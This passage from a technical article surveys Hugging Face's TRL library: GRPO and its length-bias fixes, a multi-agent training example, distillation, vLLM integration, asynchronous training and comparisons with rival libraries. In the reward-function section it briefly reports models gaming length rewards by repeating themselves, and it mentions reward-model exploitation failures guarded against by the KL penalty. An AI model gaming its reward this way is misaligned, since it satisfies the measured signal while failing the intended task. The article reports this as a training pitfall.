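DeepSeek combined this method with supervised fine-tuning to train R1. It first fine-tuned the pretrained model on a small set of long worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic, with an added reward for keeping to one language. The resulting model generated 600,000 reasoning examples, which DeepSeek mixed with 200,000 general ones for another round of supervised fine-tuning. A final round of reinforcement learning covered helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek also found that small models learned more from imitating R1's reasoning than from their own reinforcement learning.

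Open-R1, Hugging Face's project to reproduce R1, first confirmed that training a smaller model to imitate R1 works. In May 2025 it finished the first of three planned steps, releasing 350,000 of R1's solutions in mathematics, code and science, and a 7B model trained on them with TRL's SFTTrainer. The model roughly matched DeepSeek's own 7B imitation of R1. The project also published GRPO recipes, but reproducing R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was the second step.

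A GRPO user can supply several reward functions, such as one for correctness and one for format, and TRL adds up their scores.

Reward functions are easy to get wrong. The opening example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation for version 0.14, from early 2025, is supposed to reward completions close to 20 characters long, but it omits a minus sign and returns the distance from 20 as the reward. A completion of 20 characters scores 0 and one of 200 scores 180, so running the example as printed would have trained the model to avoid the target length. Correct code can also have unwanted effects. When researchers rewarded models for the length of their reasoning, the models learned to repeat themselves. TRL includes a repetition penalty to use alongside such rewards.

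### The length bias and its corrections

GRPO's original loss averages over the tokens in each answer, and then over the answers:

L = −(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ lᵢₜ

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer i and lᵢₜ is the term for its token t (essentially the advantage times the probability ratio ρ, minus any KL penalty). The division by |oᵢ| causes a problem. In the earlier example, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.54. If one is 100 tokens long, each of its tokens gets a push of −0.0054. If another is 1,000 tokens long, each gets only −0.00054. The policy therefore pays less per token for being wrong at length. For right answers the bias runs the other way, since short ones get a stronger push per token.

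DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO, adds up the loss terms for all tokens in the batch and divides by the number of tokens, so every token has the same weight. Tokens in a long wrong answer are no longer penalized less than those in a short one. But the divisor still depends on the length of the answers. Dr. GRPO, from a study of R1-Zero's training, divides by a constant instead, usually the maximum answer length times the number of answers. According to Hugging Face, this removes the length bias completely, while DAPO's version only reduces it.

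TRL's default loss now uses DAPO's division rather than GRPO's original one, and users can select either of the others with a single setting. The default KL penalty coefficient, β, also fell from 0.04 in version 0.14 to zero by version 1.6, because several studies had found that GRPO trained well without the penalty. Those studies concerned reasoning tasks, mostly with rewards that a program could check, so their results are a weaker guide for using GRPO with a learned reward model. In that case, the penalty is the main protection against failures like those in StackLLaMA and the 1B summarization runs.

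TRL supports three of DAPO's four other parts. It can ignore answers cut off at the length limit, penalize answers that come close to it, and use a higher upper clipping limit (0.28 instead of 0.2) so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. As of version 1.10 in August 2026, TRL did not support the fourth, dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers all have the same reward and draws new prompts until the batch is full. TRL users can see how many groups are wasted but have to avoid them by other means, such as choosing questions of suitable difficulty beforehand.

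GRPO can use much smaller groups of answers than usual. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question for R1, but a later study matched the performance of 16-answer GRPO with two, using much less compute. When one of the two answers is right and the other is wrong, GRPO raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one, which makes it close to DPO on a pair the policy has just generated.

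### Tools and teams of agents

The policy can pause partway through a completion to call a tool, such as a search program or a calculator, then read the result and continue. The advantage for everything the policy wrote then comes from the score for the final outcome. TRL excludes the tool's output when it counts completion length, since the policy did not write it.

In November 2026, Hugging Face published an example in which four agents, all running on the same 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had to learn to communicate. Each agent receives a whole number from 1 to 99 and knows only its own number and its teammates' names. The agents can send messages and read their inboxes. The team succeeds if any member submits all four numbers in order, including duplicates.

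智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news outlet, explains the reward. A failed attempt gets 0. A successful one gets

reward = 1 − 0.25 × (tokens generated / 36,864)

where 36,864 is the team's total allowance. A team that succeeds with half its allowance scores 0.875. Sending a message earns nothing in itself. The team attempts each problem eight times, and the program compares the eight rewards as GRPO does. All four agents share the advantage of their attempt, so an agent that stayed silent gets the same credit as one that shared its number.

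The main run used eight H200 GPUs, seven to generate attempts and one to train, and made 75 updates with 256 team attempts each. The success rate rose from an average of 6.6% over the first five updates to 82.3% over the last five, while the tokens per attempt fell by 37%, from about 12,800 to 8,000. The trained team solved 26 of 32 new problems. The agents had learned to broadcast, and messages to the whole team rose from 2.4 to 5.7 per attempt. The most efficient solution is for each of the four agents to send exactly one broadcast, but they did this in only 18% of attempts.

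Training also raised the success rate more than repeated attempts did. Early in the run, eight tries at a problem produced at least one success 37.5% of the time and used about 103,000 tokens. After training, a single try succeeded 82.3% of the time and used about 8,000 tokens. This comparison leaves out the training itself, which took 19,200 team attempts.

The TRL team separately ran a smaller version of the example on two H100 GPUs. The run took 4.8 hours and made 50 updates, each using about 150 attempts. Hugging Face reported that at the 50th update, the team of agents solved 60.9% of held-out problems. That is lower than in the main run, but the model had trained on less than half as many attempts, so the gap is weak evidence about the software. The task is also artificial, since no agent could solve it alone. Hugging Face left for later posts in the series the question of whether a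 team does better than one agent with the same budget on ordinary tasks.

### Preferences and teachers as the training signal

Some of TRL's online trainers use comparisons or another model's probabilities instead of separate scores. Hugging Face's index for version 1.10 listed the first three below as experimental.

In online DPO, the policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a reward or judge model picks the better one. The trainer then applies the DPO loss to the pair, so training no longer depends on other models' answers.

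Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) learns from the same comparisons and adds an exploration bonus, which encourages the policy to try answers that the starting model would rarely write. Without the bonus, such answers would seldom reach the judge. With the bonus set to zero, XPO is the same as Online DPO.

Nash-MD was designed for a preference model that takes two answers together and estimates which one people would prefer. It looks for a policy whose answers no competing policy can beat more than half the time, a goal that makes sense even when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. TRL's example instead uses an ordinary reward model, which cannot represent such cycles because giving each answer a single score always produces a consistent ranking.

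In on-policy distillation, the training signal comes from a teacher, usually a larger model. The student generates a completion, and the teacher computes its own probability for every possible token at each position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A reward for a correct answer provides one number for thousands of tokens, whereas the teacher provides feedback on each token.

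TRL's experimental trainer for Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD) can mix the student's own completions with a fixed dataset, while the stable DistillationTrainer always uses the student's own completions. Users can adjust how both trainers measure the distance between the student and teacher models. One extreme pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might generate, and the other pushes it to avoid outputs the teacher is unlikely to generate.

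## Memory, generation speed and comparison with other libraries

Online training methods all spend time generating completions, and PPO also keeps several models in memory at once. TRL relies largely on other libraries to deal with both problems.

### Transformers, Accelerate and PEFT

Transformers supplies the model code and the general trainer that TRL's trainers wrap. Accelerate, another Hugging Face library, spreads that trainer's work over several GPUs or machines. In its simplest mode, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch, and the GPUs average their gradients before each update.

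Keeping a full copy of the model on each GPU soon takes too much memory. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and the optimizer's running averages, or 320 GB for a model with 20 billion parameters. Accelerate can pass the work to DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library, or FSDP, a similar system built into PyTorch. Both divide the model among the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the missing parts of a layer just before it needs them.

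PEFT (Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning) reduces how much there is to train. Its best-known method, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many as W. Only these need gradients and running averages.

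### Twenty billion parameters on a 24 GB card

In March 2023 TRL's maintainers used LoRA to run PPO on GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, on one consumer GPU with 24 GB of memory. According to the v0.4.0 release notes, the model takes up 40 GB in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Storing each weight in 8 bits halves that to about 20 GB, leaving about 4 GB for the adapters, their gradients and the working memory for each batch.

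PPO also needs a reference model, which would normally take another 20 GB. But LoRA never changes the original weights, so the program can compute the reference probabilities with the model it is training by switching the adapters off and then back on.

The task was again to write positive film reviews. Hugging Face's *Examples of using peft with trl to finetune 8-bit models* lists three scripts. The first trains an adapter to write IMDB reviews, the second merges it into the model's weights, and the third trains a new adapter for sentiment. Hugging Face later added a separate adapter for the reward model, so that one base model could supply the policy, the reference and the reward. It called this setup experimental and said it had not extensively tested whether training converges.

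The demonstration showed that such a run fits in memory, but sentiment is easy to train for. In *trlX*, the paper on a rival library, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) give better evidence that LoRA preserves quality. They trained GPT-NeoX on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, using an offline reinforcement-learning method. Full training reached a maximum reward of −1.88 in 156 minutes on 32 GPUs. Training with LoRA on the last eight layers reached −1.89 in 28 minutes on 16 GPUs, about an eleventh of the GPU time.

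### Why generation takes so long

In von Werra's first experiment, updating GPT-2 took longer than generating the reviews. Now that models write long reasoning, generation takes longer than updating. A trainer can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel, but a model has to write them one after another because each depends on those before it.

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey the maintainers wrote while designing their asynchronous trainer, calculates how long generation takes for an example GRPO step with 64 prompts and eight completions per prompt, or 512 completions in total. On one H100 GPU, vLLM generates about 6,300 tokens a second with a 7B model and 1,200 with a 32B model, added up across all the completions it is generating at once.

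| Length of each completion | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 8,000 tokens | 11 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 32,000 tokens | 45 minutes | 3.7 hours |

These times are for a single training step. Eight GPUs would cut the longest time to about 28 minutes if speed rose in proportion. The figures assume that all completions are the same length. In practice, one completion for a prompt may be 1,000 tokens long and another 32,000, and GRPO can't compute the group's advantages until the longest completion is finished.

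### vLLM on shared or separate GPUs

While generating text, a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. vLLM keeps these results in small blocks wherever there is free memory, instead of reserving one continuous stretch for each completion. This lets more completions fit on the GPU at once, which makes generation much faster than with the standard Transformers code.

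TRL at first ran vLLM only as a server, on separate GPUs from the trainer. On a machine with eight GPUs, a user might give four to vLLM and four to the trainer, and each group would sit idle while the other worked. Version 0.18.0 let vLLM and the trainer share the same GPUs. Hugging Face's *No GPU left behind* (2025) introduced this option as a remedy for the idle time.

vLLM now shares GPUs with the trainer by default, according to Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration*. It runs inside the training process, so every GPU is used for both generation and training, and the new weights don't have to cross a network. The two programs have to share GPU memory, but vLLM's sleep mode helps by releasing memory while the trainer works. Separate GPUs are still useful when a model leaves no room for vLLM beside the trainer, and they are necessary for generating and training at the same time.

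When vLLM runs on a separate server, the trainer has to send it the new weights after an update. Each reinforcement-learning library used to have its own code for this. When the vLLM project built the function into vLLM, it noted that most of these versions had ended up very similar (vLLM, 2026). TRL now uses vLLM's function. In Hugging Face's *Speeding Up Training*, users start vLLM's ordinary server with a weight-transfer setting, whereas older instructions had them start a special TRL version.

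### Two probabilities for the same token

Even with identical weights, vLLM and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities. Their different GPU programs may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result because computers round after each addition. Batch size can also change the order. In AsyncGRPOTrainer, vLLM works in bfloat16 while the trainer computes gradients in 32-bit precision. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator* traces a failure to converge to this difference in precision.

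Some causes are ordinary software settings. Hugging Face's *vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes how the developers of PipelineRL, a library from ServiceNow, moved to a new version of vLLM. They had to fix four things before the new version matched the old one, including vLLM's default settings and the precision of the model's last layer. They made these fixes before considering any change to the training loss.

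The standard correction is an importance ratio:

w = p(token) in the trainer / p(token) in vLLM

If vLLM gave a token a probability of 10% and the trainer gives it 12%, the ratio w is 1.2. vLLM samples that token less often than the trainer's version of the model would, so each occurrence is weighted by 1.2 in the update. Libraries usually cap the ratio because small errors multiply over a long answer. If the trainer's probability were 1.01 times vLLM's at each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 21,000.

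The ratio can't correct every difference. Some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, and reweighting the sampled tokens can't make up for the excluded ones. Mixture-of-experts models add another difference because they send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A rounding difference can send a token to one expert in vLLM and a different one in the trainer, so the update changes weights that weren't used to generate the text. DeepSeek addressed both problems in its V3.2 model by recording the experts and the excluded tokens during generation and using the same ones in training.

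vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) gives an example from the AI cloud company Fireworks, which trained the model GLM-5.2. The KL divergence between generation and training was only about 0.013, yet clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens and the reward collapsed around step 20. A run in which the two programs matched bit for bit had no clipped tokens and stayed stable. An earlier demonstration, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, had achieved an exact match on Qwen3 1.7B using TorchTitan, a PyTorch training library. For a long run, making the programs agree therefore looks safer than relying on the ratio alone.

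### AsyncGRPOTrainer

GRPOTrainer alternates between generation and training, even when vLLM has its own GPUs. AsyncGRPOTrainer runs both at the same time. A background worker sends prompts to vLLM, scores the completions, computes their advantages and puts them in a queue. The trainer takes batches from the queue and sends vLLM new weights after a set number of updates, according to Hugging Face's *Asynchronous GRPO*.

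The policy may change before a completion reaches the trainer. The trainer discards any completion that is more than `max_staleness` weight transfers old. To reduce wasted generation, the worker also limits how many requests it has open at once. By default, this limit is `max_staleness` times the number of completions in each update. With a `max_staleness` of 4 and 32 completions per update, the worker keeps up to 128 requests open.

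For completions within the limit, the trainer uses the clipped probability ratio from GRPO's loss. The denominator is the probability that vLLM recorded when it generated the token, so the ratio accounts for both an older policy and numerical mismatch between vLLM and the trainer. A higher limit keeps the GPUs busier, but the policy then learns from completions generated by older versions of itself. Griggs and Moritz (2025), in *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs*, warn that overlapping generation and training in this way complicates learning and may destabilize it.

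Eight of the 16 libraries in Hugging Face's survey coordinate this work with Ray, a system that starts programs across many machines, assigns them GPUs and restarts them after a crash. TRL's maintainers chose ordinary Python threads and a queue instead. This choice leaves less to install and debug, but TRL lacks Ray's crash recovery, which matters most in runs that last for days. In version 1.3, the trainer worked across GPUs only with FSDP2, the newer form of FSDP, not with DeepSpeed.

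### Sending only the weights that changed

A 7B model in bfloat16 takes up 14 GB, and an asynchronous trainer may have to send all of it to vLLM after every update. In May 2026 Hugging Face introduced a way to send only the weights that changed. An update usually leaves about 99% of the weights unchanged, at least in the 16-bit form that vLLM receives.

The reason is that a bfloat16 number has seven bits for its fraction, which gives 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight w therefore moves to a neighbouring value only if it changes by roughly |w|/256 or more. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) gives 0.019 as a typical weight, for which the threshold is about 0.00007. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one update changes a weight by about 0.000003, roughly 25 times less than that threshold.

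The trainer keeps its own weights in higher precision, so the small changes build up until a weight rounds to the next 16-bit value. At this rate, that takes around 40 updates in the same direction, so few of the 16-bit weights change in any one step. In the PULSE paper, which Hugging Face cites, Mihai and Belilovsky measured this over 400 steps on models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On average, about 99% of the weights stayed the same, and the figure never fell below 98%.

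TRL copies the 16-bit weights before each update, compares them with the new ones, and saves the position and value of each changed weight. Each position takes four bytes and each value takes two. A full copy takes two bytes per weight, so if 1% of the weights change, the file is about 3% as large as a full copy. On Qwen3-0.6B, the transfer fell from 1.2 GB to between 20 and 35 MB. The maintainers first tried to predict the changes from the optimizer's statistics, but this found only about 30% of them.

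The trainer can upload the file to storage on Hugging Face, and vLLM downloads it from there, so the two don't need to share a network. One logged transfer took 9.4 seconds, but vLLM stopped generating for only 1.1 of them. Hugging Face trained a model to play Wordle this way, with the trainer, vLLM and the game on three separate machines. By default, TRL sends a full copy at every tenth transfer, so a new server can catch up without replaying the whole run.

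The method requires both sides to keep an extra copy of the model in ordinary memory. Hugging Face had not yet measured the method on trainers spread over several machines. A later revision, posted on GitHub, works only if vLLM runs the model without splitting it across GPUs. This rules out the largest models, for which the savings would be greatest.

With LoRA, a trainer can reduce the transfer further by sending only the adapter, which Hugging Face estimates at about 50 MB for a 7B model with rank-32 adapters. veRL and several other libraries in the March survey support adapter-only transfers.

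### trlX and DeepSpeed-Chat

In 2023, TRL's main open competitors were trlX, from the research group CarperAI, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat. Both were built for larger models. trlX could train models with 70 billion parameters by using two other libraries, GPT-NeoX and NeMo-Megatron, for tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrix calculations across GPUs. At the time, TRL could only place different layers on different GPUs, which Havrilla and colleagues called far less efficient.

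trlX also had its own way to save memory. It froze the lower layers of the model and shared them between the policy, the value model and the reference model. On a sentiment task, Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half the layers before the maximum reward fell, and larger models then needed nearly 50% less memory. This follows the same logic as TRL's switchable adapters.

Their speed test compared trlX with DeepSpeed-Chat on PPO, using Meta's OPT models:

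| Model size | trlX, samples per second per GPU | DeepSpeed-Chat, samples per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 6.7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 30 billion parameters | 0.12, all weights | 0.14, with LoRA |

The two were about equally fast on the smaller models, and the 30B figures come from different kinds of training. Havrilla and colleagues did not measure TRL's speed.

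Neither competitor appears in Griggs and Moritz's July 2025 comparison of nine libraries, chosen partly for recent activity, or in Hugging Face's two comparisons from March 2026. Both seem to have dropped out of the main competition. In 2023, TRL had fewer ways to split a large model, but its maintainers kept adding new training methods.

### OpenRLHF and veRL

OpenRLHF and ByteDance's veRL (also written verl) are closer rivals today. Both use Ray to coordinate separate programs for generation and training. The table draws mainly on the comparison Hugging Face published with version 1.0, so TRL's maintainers made most of these judgements.

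| | TRL | OpenRLHF | veRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | no separate system | Ray | Ray |
| Training large models | DeepSpeed or FSDP | DeepSpeed | FSDP or Megatron, tested at 671 billion parameters |
| Preference methods | DPO, KTO, ORPO and others | DPO | none, according to Hugging Face; DPO, according to Griggs and Moritz |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, DAPO and others |
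| Setup effort | low | high | very high |

Griggs and Moritz broadly agree about the libraries' strengths. They describe TRL as simple and well integrated with Hugging Face's other software, and recommend veRL for large models or strict performance requirements. But they also have an interest in the result, because they wrote for Anyscale, the company behind Ray, while developing their own reinforcement-learning library. Their main criticism of TRL, that it could not train a model over many turns in an arbitrary environment, is out of date because GRPOTrainer now supports tools and custom environments.

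Some of Hugging Face's ratings are questionable. Its version 1.0 table lists PipelineRL as not supporting LoRA, but its survey from three weeks earlier lists PipelineRL as supporting LoRA through PEFT. The table also rates TRL's setup effort as low, but that rating is for a single GPU. AsyncGRPOTrainer needs at least two GPUs and a separate vLLM server, and in version 1.3 users had to override a conflict between the Transformers and vLLM versions it required.

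veRL's clearest advantage is in training very large models. It can use Megatron, NVIDIA's library for splitting a model in several ways at once, including tensor parallelism and placing different experts on different GPUs. TRL had no native tensor parallelism for training as of version 1.0, though vLLM can split a model this way for generation. Hugging Face named better support for mixture-of-experts models as one of its next steps. Without a way to place experts on particular GPUs, systems such as DeepSpeed gather every expert for each pass through the model, even though each token uses only a few.

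veRL's design has its own bottleneck. One central program directs the work and also passes data between the parts, which becomes slow with images, video or other large data. In version 0.7, verl's developers introduced an experimental system that carries the data separately. OpenRLHF, like TRL, can now overlap generation and training. Its queue holds one batch by default, and OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout* gives the same trade-off as TRL's staleness limit: a longer queue is faster but leaves the training data further behind the policy.

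The most detailed speed test involving TRL is Red Hat's *async grpo open fast and performant* (2025), which promoted Red Hat's own library, Async-GRPO. Red Hat trained a 1.5B model on mathematics using two machines with 16 H100 GPUs in total. Each library had the same data and settings, and vLLM handled generation. With eight completions per prompt, Async-GRPO was 11 times as efficient as TRL 0.16.0 and 42% more efficient than veRL 0.2.0. With 32 completions, it was 12.5 times as efficient as TRL and 29% more efficient than veRL. By implication, veRL was roughly eight to ten times as fast as TRL.

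That result is now out of date. TRL 0.16.0 could run vLLM only on separate GPUs and had no asynchronous trainer. Red Hat itself expected GPU sharing, then still in development, to double TRL's speed.
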